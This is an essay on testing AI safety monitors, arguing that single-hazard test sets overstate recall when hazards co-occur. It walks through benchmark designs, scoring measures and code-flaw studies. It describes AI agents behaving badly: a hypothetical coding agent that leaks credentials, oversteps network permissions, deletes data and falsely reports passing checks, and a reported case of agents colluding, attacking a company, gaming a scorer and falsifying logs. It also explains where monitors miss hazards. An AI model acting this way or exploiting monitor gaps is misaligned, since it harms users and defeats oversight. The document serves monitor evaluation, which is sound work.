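# Test sets with co-occurring hazards for AI monitors that watch for several hazards

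## What a monitor for several hazards reports, and how it is usually tested

A monitor is a system, usually a model, that reads another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and reports hazards. A hazard is one kind of harmful content or conduct that the monitor is meant to report, such as a leaked password or instructions for making a weapon. Some monitors screen users' prompts to a chatbot, some screen the chatbot's replies, and some read the transcript of an agent, a model that runs commands and edits files on someone's behalf. Researchers usually call monitors for chatbots guard models or guardrails.

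Many monitors check for several hazards in one reading, but most harmful examples in their test sets contain only one. A good score therefore shows that a monitor can find a hazard that appears alone. The usual scores don't show whether it would also find the second and third hazards in an input that contains several.

A company might run a monitor over its coding agent's transcripts to look for exposed credentials, unauthorised network access, destructive file changes and false reports of results. One session can contain all four. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to repair a nightly job that keeps failing. The agent prints a configuration file, including a password, into a log that the whole company can read. It connects to a server outside its permitted list to fetch a missing library. The job still fails, so the agent deletes the folder of old records that triggers the error. Then it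 reports that the job works and that all checks passed, although it ran no checks. The four hazards occur together without anyone planning it, because each step responds to a problem left by the previous one.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes something similar on a very large scale. In July 2026 OpenAI put a large number of agents through a test of hacking skill, each supposedly in isolation. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents also worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions, always in small ways. Since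 the 700 attackers came from the message board, each of their runs contained at least two kinds of misconduct. Many probably contained three, because METR traces the attack to the agents' effort to understand the scorer.

METR tried to sort the more than 70,000 messages and files on the board into mutually exclusive categories so that it could chart them. It merged the categories for attempts to trick the scorer and attempts to tamper with logs because its classifier was so unreliable at telling them apart. When categories are mutually exclusive, even a perfect classifier has to put a message about both kinds of attempt in only one category.

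### Four forms of answer

A monitor's simplest output is a verdict of safe or unsafe. For the coding session above, "unsafe" is correct, but it would also be correct if the agent had only printed the password.

A monitor can also name one best category. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model from Alibaba that works this way. Its prompt lists 28 categories of risk plus one for safe text, and instructs the model to give the "single most relevant category ID". The model's first output token is the code of that category, and a short prose explanation can follow. The explanation may well mention a second hazard, but software that acts only on the code will not respond to it. The limit comes from training, where each example pairs a text with one classification token and one explanation.

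Along with the code, YuFeng-XGuard produces a probability for every category, and these probabilities add up to one. The operator can set a separate threshold, the lowest score that counts as a detection, for each category. Under the published rule, an input counts as unsafe only if the most probable category reaches its threshold. Lin and colleagues used thresholds of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for replies in their experiments. Read literally, the rule can pass a reply that contains two hazards as safe. For example, if the model gives 0.45 to one hazard, 0.45 to another and 0.10 to "safe", neither hazard reaches 0.8. The format allows such a split, but testing would be needed to show whether the model produces one in practice.

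*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes a family of smaller classifiers that can return a set of categories. A model reads the text and a list of candidate labels, then computes one score per label. It converts each score into a separate probability and reports every label whose probability reaches the threshold, which is 0.5 unless the operator changes it. The probabilities need not add up to one, so four hazards can each have a probability of 0.9. Stepanov and Smechov chose this design for toxicity because one text may express several types of it at once. Opir also has a safe-or-unsafe mode, and its smallest versions, built for cheap hardware, are meant only for that mode.

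The remaining form is a score for each hazard, such as Opir's probabilities before the threshold turns them into yes or no. An operator can reduce scores to a set, a set to one category, and a category to a verdict, but cannot reverse these steps.

How much that loss matters depends on what happens after the monitor answers. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, defend the plain verdict on the ground that a production system must either block content or allow it. This seems fair for a chatbot filter, because once the filter has blocked a prompt, failing to name a second hazard in it does little harm. But in the coding agent's case, someone has to replace the leaked password, look into the outside connection, restore the deleted records and run the checks that never ran. If the monitor reports only the deletion, that person will restore the records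 but leave the password in the log.

### Recall, false alarms and the averages

Six transcripts are enough to define the measures that papers on monitors use. The middle column gives the correct answer and the right-hand column gives the monitor's answer.

| Transcript | Hazards present | Hazards reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | credentials, network, files, false report | credentials, network |
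| 2 | credentials | credentials |
| 3 | credentials, false report | credentials, false report |
| 4 | network | network |
| 5 | none | none |
| 6 | none | files |

Per-hazard recall is the share of inputs containing a given hazard for which the monitor reports that hazard. Three transcripts contain exposed credentials and the monitor reports all three, so recall is 3/3. Recall is 2/2 for network access, 1/2 for false reports and 0/1 for destructive file changes.

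The false-alarm rate for a hazard is the share of inputs without that hazard in which the monitor reports it anyway. Five transcripts have no destructive file change, and the monitor reports one in transcript 6, so the rate for that hazard is 1/5. Papers often give precision instead, which is the share of the monitor's reports that are right. Here, six of the monitor's seven reports are right.

Lowering the threshold can raise recall, but it can also raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose the monitor gave destructive file changes a score of 0.42 in transcript 1, where they happened, and 0.41 in transcript 4, where they did not. With the threshold at 0.5, it reports them in neither transcript. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes it report them in both, which raises recall on that hazard from 0/1 to 1/1 and the false-alarm rate from 1/5 to 2/5.

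The same trade-off between recall and precision can decide a published ranking. Qwen Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, has a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe, which gave Qwen Guard a recall of 84% and first place among 14 models. If they had counted it as safe, recall would have been 47% and the model would have come tenth, but its precision would have risen from 69% to 89%. A recall figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the threshold, or with the labelling choice that acts as one.

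There are two common ways to average results across all hazards into one number. The micro average pools all labels, so frequent hazards dominate it. The six transcripts contain eight hazards in total and the monitor found six, so micro recall is 6/8, or 0.75. The macro average computes recall for each hazard and weights the results equally, which gives (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) / 4, or about 0.63. Both averages can be fairly high even when the monitor misses almost every instance of one hazard. Many papers apply these averages to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, instead of recall.

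Stepanov and Smechov report that their largest model reaches an average macro F1 of 0.80 over 12 safe-or-unsafe datasets. Macro F1 here is the mean of the F1 scores for the classes "safe" and "unsafe", so it does not measure performance on individual hazards.

Exact match, a strict measure, is the share of inputs on which the reported set equals the true set. The monitor gets transcripts 2, 3, 4 and 5 exactly right, so it scores 4/6. Any-flag recall, a lenient measure, is the share of harmful inputs on which the monitor raises at least one flag, whichever hazard it names. The monitor scores 4/4 even though it misses half of the hazards in transcript 1. *GMP* (2026), a content-moderation benchmark built around violations that occur together, adds a measure of intermediate strictness called coverage, which is the share of true labels found in each harmful example, averaged over those examples.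 For the transcripts in the table, coverage is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or about 0.88.

### Hazard count and duty count

An input's hazard count is the number of hazards present in it, and a monitor's duty count is the number of hazards it has to look for in one pass. In the table, the duty count is always four because the company asks about the same four hazards each time. The hazard count ranges from zero in transcripts 5 and 6 to four in transcript 1.

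A high duty count or a high hazard count could hurt recall, and the remedies differ. Suppose the monitor misses the false report in transcript 1. The company could show it the same transcript and ask only about false reports, which lowers the duty count to one and leaves the hazard count at four. If the monitor now finds the false report, the longer list of duties contributed to the miss, and four separate passes may be worth running. The company could instead keep all four questions and use an otherwise similar transcript in which the false report is the only hazard. If the monitor finds it there, the other hazards probably caused the miss, and splitting up the questions might not help.

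A monitor's design affects the two numbers separately. With its built-in categories, YuFeng-XGuard has a duty count of 28, but it can name at most one hazard, whatever the hazard count. Opir's operator sets the duty count by supplying the list of labels, but Opir's scores are independent only in the final step. The model reads the text and the whole list of labels together, so adding a label could in principle shift the scores of the others.

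Most test sets test only the duty count. They ask the monitor about a dozen or more categories, but each example contains only one hazard. A monitor can therefore pass with a high duty count without being tested on any example with a hazard count above one.

### Why each example usually holds one hazard

Test sets favour single-hazard examples largely because their builders want to cover a long list of harms. An older, influential example is *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang et al., 2024), which draws 314 narrow risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies and groups them into 45 broader ones. Zeng, Yang and colleagues found that even the most extensive of three leading benchmarks touched only 71% of the 45, and they built their own to fill such gaps. They wrote each prompt to target one specific category, and low overlap between categories was one of their quality aims.

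That choice keeps the test set smaller. Zeng and colleagues had 5,694 prompts, or about 18 for each of 314 categories. Those categories form 49,141 possible pairs, so even one prompt per pair would have needed a test set more than eight times as large.

Newer work still aims to improve coverage. *SingGuard* (2026) criticises earlier test sets for incomplete coverage within categories and introduces a set of 56,340 examples for guard models that handle images as well as text. Each example has a safety label and one risk category or rule title.

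Labelling every hazard also takes more work. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the industry body MLCommons with 12 hazard categories and two sets of 12,000 prompts, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Every prompt belongs to one category. Under the standard, a reply may be unacceptable under a different category or under several, but human annotators judge only whether it is unacceptable under any of them. One set of 12,000 replies therefore needs 12,000 judgements, while a full record of all 12 hazards would need 144,000. But if a chatbot answers a prompt from the hate category with someone's home address, the benchmark presumably counts the failure under hate rather than privacy.

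Single-hazard examples also make results by category easy to read, because each failure belongs to only one category, and they make grading easier. Zeng and colleagues wrote separate grading instructions for each of their 314 categories and had a model apply them. The model's agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance), was 0.86, compared with 0.69 in earlier work that used one set of instructions for everything. The method depends on knowing in advance which category a prompt belongs to. A prompt that belonged to two categories would have to be graded under both sets of instructions, with a rule for combining the grades.

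AIR-Bench and AILuminate test chat models, not monitors, though people sometimes cite such benchmarks as if they tested monitors. AIR-Bench scored 22 chat models by how often they refused risky requests. AILuminate grades chatbots on their replies and uses monitors only as graders, since MLCommons built its automatic evaluator partly from fine-tuned guard models. The single-hazard design is less of a problem for testing chat models, because refusing a request that contains two hazards deals with both, whereas a monitor that names only one has missed the other.

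Harsh and colleagues compared 14 monitors, or guard models, on 79,331 text samples pooled from four public datasets and sorted into eight categories, from violence to health misinformation. They do not state whether a sample can have more than one category, but their numbers suggest that it cannot. The eight category counts add up to 78,380, just under the total number of samples, which includes safe ones. The largest source is a collection of web text with a separate score for each of several kinds of toxicity. Harsh and colleagues removed "the flirtation category" from it as a block of 31,921 texts, which only makes sense if each text had been assigned to a single category.

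Harsh and colleagues also reduced every monitor's output to safe or unsafe so that they could compare 14 models with different output formats. Meta's Llama Guard returns codes for 14 kinds of violation, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard returns safety categories, but the comparison used neither the codes nor the categories. DuoGuard produces 12 separate scores, and a sample counted as unsafe if any score exceeded 0.5.

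Stepanov and Smechov compared 11 systems on the safe-or-unsafe verdict but only four on categories. They left the large generative monitors out of the category comparison, explaining that these write free text and do not return a full list of category scores. One of the excluded monitors, Nemotron Safety Guard, does name categories, so it seems possible in principle, with more work, to compare the sets of categories that monitors report.

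Because the 14-model comparison reduces each monitor's output to a verdict, its category scores don't measure whether a monitor identified the right category. Harsh and colleagues report that Qwen Guard has a recall of 73% on threats, the hardest category on average, but this figure counts a threat flagged as profanity as a success. Qwen Guard therefore recognised a threat as a threat in at most 73% of the samples labelled as threats. If a sample contained both a threat and a slur, the dataset kept only one label and the monitor needed to raise only one flag, so the score doesn't measure whether the monitor noticed both.

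## Why one hazard per example overstates performance

A company that monitors its coding agents wants to know what share of their false reports the monitor will catch. Some false reports will be the only hazard in their transcript, and others will appear alongside a leaked password or a deleted folder. Recall in deployment is a weighted average over all of them. For a hazard h:

deployed recall on h = Σₖ w(k) × r(k)

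Here k is the number of hazards in an input, w(k) is the share of h's occurrences that fall in inputs with k hazards, and r(k) is the monitor's recall on h in those inputs. A single-hazard test set measures only r(1). Anyone who reports that result as the monitor's recall on h assumes either that h always occurs alone or that other hazards don't affect whether the monitor finds it.

Suppose 35% of false reports occur with another hazard, and the monitor catches 40% of those and 95% of the false reports that occur alone. Deployed recall is then 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.40, or about 0.76. The monitor would miss about 24 of every 100 false reports, while the company would have expected 5 misses from the single-hazard test.

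The single-hazard test overstates recall here by about 0.19, which is the share of false reports that occur alongside another hazard (0.35) multiplied by the drop in recall when they do (0.55). If either number is close to zero, the test gives nearly the right recall.

The share is easy to underestimate because it is measured against the hazard's occurrences, not all traffic. Suppose only 40 of the company's 1,000 sessions contain more than one hazard, but those 40 contain 35 of the 100 false reports. The relevant share is then 35%, not 4%. The share also differs between hazards. An agent has little to misreport when a job goes well, so false reports probably cluster with other failures, while a password can leak in an otherwise clean session. If 80% of false reports occurred alongside other hazards, the same two recall figures would give a deployed recall of only 0.51.

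The single-hazard test overstates performance whenever a monitor's recall on a hazard that occurs with others, averaged over the hazard counts seen in deployment, is lower than its recall on that hazard alone. This is always the case if recall falls steadily as k rises. The test can also understate performance, because other hazards may raise the monitor's scores. For example, "All checks passed" looks normal at the end of a quiet session but may get a higher score after a deleted folder. If recall on false reports were 0.70 alone and 0.90 with other hazards, and the share occurring with other hazards were still the original 35%, deployed recall would be 0.77, and the single-hazard test would understate it by 0.07. The direction and size of the error have to be measured, and both could differ between hazards.

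Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. Their term for recall is "sensitivity", the share of patients with a disease whom a test detects. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein first reported in 1978 that sensitivity could differ between groups of patients. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) call this variation the "spectrum effect" and warn against comparing tests evaluated in different populations. The closest parallel to mixed hazards is in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, which examines how well tissue examination detects a stomach bacterium and lists a patient's other illnesses among the possible causes of false negatives. The usual advice in medicine is to report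 accuracy separately for the groups in which it differs.

### How counting any flag hides the loss

Adding mixed examples to a test set does not help if the monitor is still scored only on whether it answers safe or unsafe. For example, a monitor might report hazard A in 95% of inputs that contain both A and B, but report B in only 40%. If its misses on A and B are independent, it misses both in 3% of these inputs (0.05 × 0.60) and raises at least one flag on the other 97%. That is higher than the 95% it would get on inputs containing A alone, even though it misses B in 60% of the mixed inputs.

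A team that tries to make its test harder could therefore see the score go up. Suppose the original test has 1,000 examples, half with only A and half with only B, and the monitor catches 95% of each. The team replaces half of each group with mixed examples, leaving 250 with only A, 250 with only B and 500 with both. Any-flag recall rises from 95% to 96%, but recall on B falls from 95% to about 58%, because the monitor finds roughly 438 of the 750 instances of B. Anyone who saw only the any-flag recall would think the monitor handled the mixed examples well.

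The masking gets stronger as inputs contain more hazards. A monitor that finds each of four hazards only half the time, again independently, misses all four in one input out of 16, so its any-flag recall is about 94%.

Real misses may not be independent. A monitor might lose track of a long stretch of transcript and miss everything in it. In the A-and-B case, any-flag recall is lowest when the monitor finds B only where it also finds A. It is then exactly 95%, because every report of A already counts as a flag. So even if the monitor misses every case of B, any-flag recall will not fall as long as recall on A holds up, though it might not rise either.

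Single-hazard examples make it easy to overlook the difference between flagging a prompt and identifying its hazard. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to imitate Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B and scored them on both. Llama Guard flagged 73.6% of 5,761 harmful prompts under some category. The classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model, flagged 77.1% but also raised more false alarms. On a balanced subset of 1,176 prompts, Llama Guard had the higher F1 averaged over seven hazard categories, at 0.556 versus 0.500, though the confidence intervals overlapped slightly.

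Each prompt in that benchmark has at most one category label. Most of the misses were harmful prompts that the models classified as safe, rather than prompts they put in the wrong category. When most errors are of this kind, a flag usually means the monitor has found the only labelled hazard. In an example with four hazards, the same flag may mean it has found only one of them.

### When one flag is enough

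Harsh and colleagues' defence of the plain verdict suggests the objection that the monitor may not need to find the second hazard if the first flag already stops the input.

The objection is right when every flag leads to the same block. Suppose the company checks each script before its agent runs it and rejects any script the monitor flags. If the agent submits a script that would print the password and delete the old records, a flag for either hazard prevents both. If the agent then removes the deletion and resubmits the script, printing the password is the only hazard left, and a single-hazard test measures this case. Any-flag recall is a reasonable main measure for such a system, though the company would still want to know whether the monitor catches each hazard when it occurs alone.

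A flag on a finished transcript determines what people do next, since it comes too late to block anything. Their response can depend on which hazard the flag names.

The hazard a monitor names may determine how severe a case is considered. A company might review unauthorised network access once a week but treat destroyed data as an emergency. If the monitor reports only the network access in the session with the failing nightly job, the transcript goes into the weekly queue, and the backups of the deleted records may expire before anyone reads it. Published category schemes also tie severity to the category. The one that da Cruz Filho and colleagues use puts child sexual abuse material at maximum severity in every case, so a monitor that reported only the hate speech in a text that also contained such material would give the text too low a priority.

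The hazard the monitor names may also decide who receives the alert. An alert about deleted records would normally go to the team that runs the database, not to the security team that would replace the password. If the password opens a customer's system, a contract might also require the company to tell the customer within a fixed number of days, but nobody would have a reason to do so if the monitor reported only the deletion.

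Even within one team, the hazard named in an alert affects where a reviewer looks. An alert for network access sends the reviewer to the step where the agent fetched the missing library. The reviewer sees an ordinary download, reasonably judges it harmless, and closes the alert, clearing a transcript that contains three other problems. The monitor was right about the network access, but a bare "unsafe" might have worked better here because the reviewer would have had to read the whole session to find out what was wrong.

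Before running any test, a company can list the action that follows each flag. If two flags would lead to different actions, the company needs to measure recall for each one separately.

### When the labels leave hazards out

So far the test examples have had correct labels. A separate error occurs when an input contains several hazards but is labeled with only the most obvious one. The test set then includes unnoticed mixed inputs, which are scored as single-hazard examples.

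For example, a transcript might contain a leaked password and a false report but be labelled only for the password. One monitor reports both hazards, and another reports only the password. The table shows each monitor's F1 on this transcript, first against the incomplete label and then against the full one.

| Monitor's report | F1, password label only | F1, both labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| password, false report | 0.67 | 1.00 |
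| password | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The incomplete label makes the first monitor's correct report of the false claim count as a false alarm, so its precision is one half. The second monitor's miss doesn't lower its score, because nobody recorded the hazard it missed. Completing the label reverses the ranking. A team that sees many such "false alarms" may also try to get rid of them by raising the threshold for flagging false claims, and the monitor will then miss more false claims.

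It is hard to say how often hazards co-occur, partly because monitors have helped to produce the labels. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, started with labels from Llama Guard and kept one category per example because Llama Guard had assigned a single hazard in 99% of cases. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues also used Llama Guard to label their training data, and it assigned two categories to only 13 of 25,997 unsafe prompts (0.05%).

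Those figures could mean that harmful prompts rarely contain two hazards. They could also reflect how the model that produced the labels generates its answers. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* that language models tend to suppress all but one label at each step of writing an answer. If a monitor usually names one hazard and its answers become the labels, then naming one hazard will usually count as a complete answer on a test built from those labels. Human annotators can correct a wrong category, but they can't add a missing one if each example is allowed only one label.

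The list of categories also affects how many hazards are counted. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues group 12 hazards from the AILuminate standard into seven categories, and violent crime shares a category with weapons, so a prompt that contained both would have a hazard count of one. Like Opir, their classifiers score each category separately, but the training data contains almost no examples of categories occurring together. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues also note that an answer cannot earn credit on the benchmark for a second category. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers images as well as text, likewise assigns each example that isn't clearly safe to one of 15 harm categories.

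In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) re-annotated samples from three datasets of toxic text and concluded that letting annotators choose several labels can improve the quality of the data.

Three toxicity datasets from October 2025 apply this on a larger scale. Q-A-MLL contains prompts to chatbots, R-A-MLL contains chatbots' replies, and H-X-MLL contains further prompts. They share 15 categories, including "none of the above". In the training portions, one expert chose the single most salient category for each text, which kept the cost down. In the test portions, which contain 2,000, 1,000 and 2,000 texts respectively, ten annotators independently marked every category that applied, and a majority vote decided the final set. Researchers can therefore train a detector on one label per text and test it on all the labels that apply.

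Detectors trained in the ordinary way did poorly on this test. They were scored by mean average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks texts that belong to a category above those that don't, averaged over categories. A perfect score is 1. On Q-A-MLL, a detector trained on one majority-vote label per text scored 0.24, while one with the same underlying model scored 0.50 after training with a new method that estimates the missing labels. Among general-purpose models given only instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.30 and DeepSeek 0.22. On R-A-MLL the new method's lead over GPT-4o was much smaller, 0.31 to 0.27, and on H-X-MLL it scored only 0.21, against about 0.15 for both general-purpose models. The same researchers built the datasets and designed the new method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

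Which detector scores higher depends on whether the test counts every label or only the top one. On Q-A-MLL, the majority-vote detector's top category was correct for about 51% of prompts, compared with 37% for BoostLU, an existing method for learning from incomplete labels. But BoostLU had the higher mean average precision, 0.41 against 0.24. A team that checked only the top category would have picked the majority-vote detector, which was worse at ranking the full set. Some of the reversal may instead come from mean average precision giving rare categories the same weight as common ones.

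Complete labels also contain mistakes. One prompt asks for a guide to committing identity theft, and the annotators marked it as illegal activity and fraud. The best detector also flagged a privacy violation, which seems right because identity theft requires someone else's personal data, but this counts as a false alarm. The annotators marked a plain request for a film star's home address as hateful or violent content as well as a privacy violation. A detector that reported only the privacy violation would lose recall for omitting the first label, which many people would dispute. With 15 overlapping categories, some disagreement is probably unavoidable.

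The main results for these datasets use only the complete labels, so we can't tell from them how much a given detector's score changed when the labels did. A before-and-after comparison is available for ImageNet, the best-known image recognition benchmark, which has one label per image from a list of 1,000 classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled its validation images and found that 33.3% of them show objects from more than one class and that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for models trained in the conventional way on labelled images and by 5–6% for general models that handle both text and images. The conventional models had presumably learned which of several objects the old labels tended to refer to, which gave them an advantage on the old test that had little to do with recognising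 objects. An earlier partial correction of the same labels changed the ranking of models.

Monitors trained on single-label safety data may have a similar advantage. They could learn which hazard annotators usually pick, while a general model told to report every hazard would lose precision for reporting hazards that the single label leaves out.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that missing labels explain up to 60% of models' apparent mistakes. The evidence for monitors is less precise and concerns safe-or-unsafe labels rather than missing hazards. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a manual check of errors on five benchmarks traced a substantial share of them to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels.

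Part of ImageNet's improvement comes from more lenient scoring. Volkov and colleagues point out that an answer now counts as correct if it matches any of the valid labels, so a model that names the desk in a picture gets full credit even if it would have missed the computer mouse. Any-flag recall is lenient to monitors in the same way. Volkov and colleagues therefore also tested models on crops that each contain one annotated object. For a monitor, cropping out the other hazards would bring back the single-hazard test, so complete labels need to go with scoring that checks every hazard on the list.

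## What has been measured when several hazards share an input

To correct a single-hazard score, a company needs r(k), the monitor's recall on a hazard in inputs that contain k hazards. The closest thing to a controlled measurement of r(k) comes from software security, where the hazards are flaws in code. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) put one, three, five or nine types of flaw into files of similar length and asked five language models to list every type present.

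### Recall on code files with one to nine flaws

Pushkar and colleagues took 1,000 real files from GitHub in each of four languages (C, C++, Python and JavaScript). Each file was 7,500 to 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The flaws to be added came from a list of 25 common and dangerous types published by MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, read each clean file and listed the types that someone could plausibly introduce without breaking the code. The same model then rewrote the file to include the requested number of types, with instructions to make the changes subtle and leave no comments that would give them away.

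Each tested model received a file, the definitions of all 25 types, and an instruction to identify every vulnerability and return only the codes. The number of types to watch for was therefore always 25, while the number of hazards per file went from one to nine. The table gives recall on the C files, meaning the share of the requested types that the model named.

| Model | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
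| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Most of the loss in recall comes between one flaw and three. Pushkar and colleagues describe the models as "giving up" after a few issues, but the decline looks more gradual in the averages. Multiplying recall by the number of flaws shows that Llama found an average of 0.9 flaws in files with one, 1.9 in files with three, 2.7 in files with five and 4.2 in files with nine. Llama therefore found roughly four more flaws for every ten added. "Giving up" describes GPT-4o-mini better, since it found 2.0 of five flaws and only 2.7 of nine.

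Results for JavaScript were similar to those for C. Llama's score fell from 0.93 to 0.43, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.95 to 0.27. In C++, Llama's score fell from 0.82 with one flaw to 0.37 with five, then rose to 0.45 with nine.

In Python, by contrast, Llama's recall was higher with nine flaws than with one. It was 0.51 with one flaw, 0.40 with three, 0.51 with five and 0.59 with nine. Recall for GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models also fell at three flaws, then recovered and ended within 0.05 of its one-flaw value. Pushkar and colleagues suggest that several Python flaws together might trigger stronger associations in the model, or that models flag more readily in Python files with many flaws, but they tested neither idea. The drop from one flaw to three is the most consistent result, because it appears in every model and language.

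### Other explanations for the decline

A detection rate that falls as the number of flaws rises doesn't necessarily mean that one flaw makes another harder to find, because the mix of flaw types may also change. A file with one flaw can be given the type that suits it best, but a file with nine needs more than a third of the types on the list.

Suppose a model finds an easy type of flaw 95% of the time and harder types 40% of the time, whatever else the file contains. If every file has one easy flaw and any added flaws are harder, average recall is 0.95 with one flaw, 0.58 with three, 0.51 with five and 0.46 with nine. These figures are close to Llama's row in the table, even though adding flaws in this example doesn't make the others harder to find.

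Pushkar and colleagues don't break recall down by flaw type, so their results can't show how much of the decline comes from harder types. Ruling out that explanation would require matched sets, in which the same flaw appears in the same file with and without the others. Flaw type may also explain the Python results, if the single-flaw Python files happened to contain hard types.

The scores could also be lower if some requested flaws were never inserted. The scoring treats every requested flaw as present, but Pushkar and colleagues report no independent check that Qwen2.5-32B inserted each one. A model asked to insert nine subtle flaws into a long file may well leave some out, and the tested models would then lose recall for failing to find flaws that didn't exist.

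Failed insertions can't explain all of GPT-4o-mini's decline, though harder flaw types still could. Llama named 46% of the flaws requested in the nine-flaw C files, so at least that many must have been present, unless Llama was guessing. GPT-4o-mini named 30% of the requested flaws, which is at most about 65% of those present (0.30 / 0.46), whereas it found at least 90% in single-flaw files.

Failed insertions could account for all of Llama's. If Qwen2.5-32B failed to insert half of the nine flaws, Llama found over 90% of those it did insert. Llama's misses also clustered in certain files. It named exactly the right set of flaws in 5.1% of the nine-flaw C files, whereas a 46% chance of finding each flaw independently would give about 0.1%. Failed insertions would produce such clusters, but so would files that are hard to read.

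Qwen2.5-32B, which was also used to insert the flaws, had the lowest recall of the five tested models in every language at every flaw count, so inserting the flaws doesn't seem to have given it an advantage.

The near-perfect precision is harder to understand. It is 1.00 in most rows, so the models almost never named a type outside the requested ones. Yet the files came from GitHub, and Pushkar and colleagues assumed that they had no flaws to begin with. The list of 25 flaw types also contains near-synonyms, such as command injection and operating-system command injection, which a model could easily confuse. If precision is 1.00 on single-flaw files, every miss must be an empty answer. Qwen2.5-32B would then have returned an empty list for 30% of the single-flaw C files. Scores on clean files would help to explain this, but Pushkar and colleagues reported none, although they built clean versions.

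The paper also contains clerical errors. Mistral's Python results repeat its C results to the last digit, so only four models have usable Python figures. The abstract says the dataset has 40,000 files, but the methods section says 16,000, which matches 1,000 files at each of four counts in four languages. The abstract also reports Python recall below 0.30, but the lowest Python value in the tables is 0.31. These errors probably don't explain a fall from 0.94 to 0.46, but they are a good reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

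### Newer models also miss defects

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. Some recent tests include inputs with several defects, but they don't report how recall changes with the number of defects.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark for agents that audit smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The benchmark contains 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, or about three per audit. OpenAI observed that agents looking for flaws "sometimes stop after identifying a single issue". The agents did better at exploiting flaws, where they had an explicit goal of continuing until they had drained the funds. This supports the idea that models can stop too early, and the agents included GPT-5.3-Codex, a much stronger model than any in the code experiment. But OpenAI doesn't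 report recall by number of flaws, so it isn't clear how often agents stopped early or whether they were more likely to do so when there were more flaws.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into a form that a computer can check, reports results for more recent models. Models had three attempts to identify the defects in each item. On average, a model missed 64.0% of the defects on all three attempts. Kimi K3 did best at complete diagnosis, finding every defect in at least one attempt for 40.2% of the items, compared with 37.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Further attempts helped only a little. Astra's F1 on defects was 47.8% on a single attempt and 52.6% on the best of three.

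A monitor built on a 2026 model could therefore still leave much unreported, at least on hard material. But these results don't show that the presence of one defect causes models to miss another, because the models might have missed the same defects had each been the only one in its item.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) is closer to a controlled design. It uses 30 documents with exactly five planted errors in each, one from each of five types. Since the count never changes, the results can't show an effect of hazard count. The fixed mix of types is still useful, because a version of the experiment that left out some of the errors in a balanced way would vary the count without the changing mix that makes the code results so hard to interpret.

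### Models that choose too few answers

Language models may tend to give short lists, whether or not the items are hazards. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 multiple-choice questions, each with at least two correct options. The questions come from six areas, and 255 of them ask which of eight labels apply to a toxic text. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose exactly the right set for 41.8% of all questions.

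Most models chose too few options. Llama 3.1 70B chose about 1.1 fewer than the correct number on average, even though the prompt stated that every question had at least two correct answers. The shortfall grew with the number of correct answers. Xu and colleagues think this happens because most training data and benchmarks have one right answer per question.

Some strong models had almost no average shortfall. GPT-4.1 chose 0.04 too few options per question, Gemini 2.5 chose 0.01 too few, and Grok 3 chose 0.06 too many, although o3 chose 0.39 too few. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 still got the number right on fewer than half of the questions, so they must have chosen too many on some and too few on others. An average near zero could hide the pattern that matters for monitors, if a model chooses too many options when two are correct and too few when ten are.

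Even if correct answers are treated as hazards, the growing shortfall may not be an effect of hazard count, because the questions differ in other ways. Those on law and biomedicine have 15 options and more than five correct answers on average, while those on news and events have six options and about two and a half correct answers. Legal texts also average about 5,800 words, compared with about 800 for news. A model that chooses too few answers on a legal question may be struggling with the longer list or the longer text. The benchmark also has no equivalent of r(1) to compare with, because no question has exactly one correct answer.

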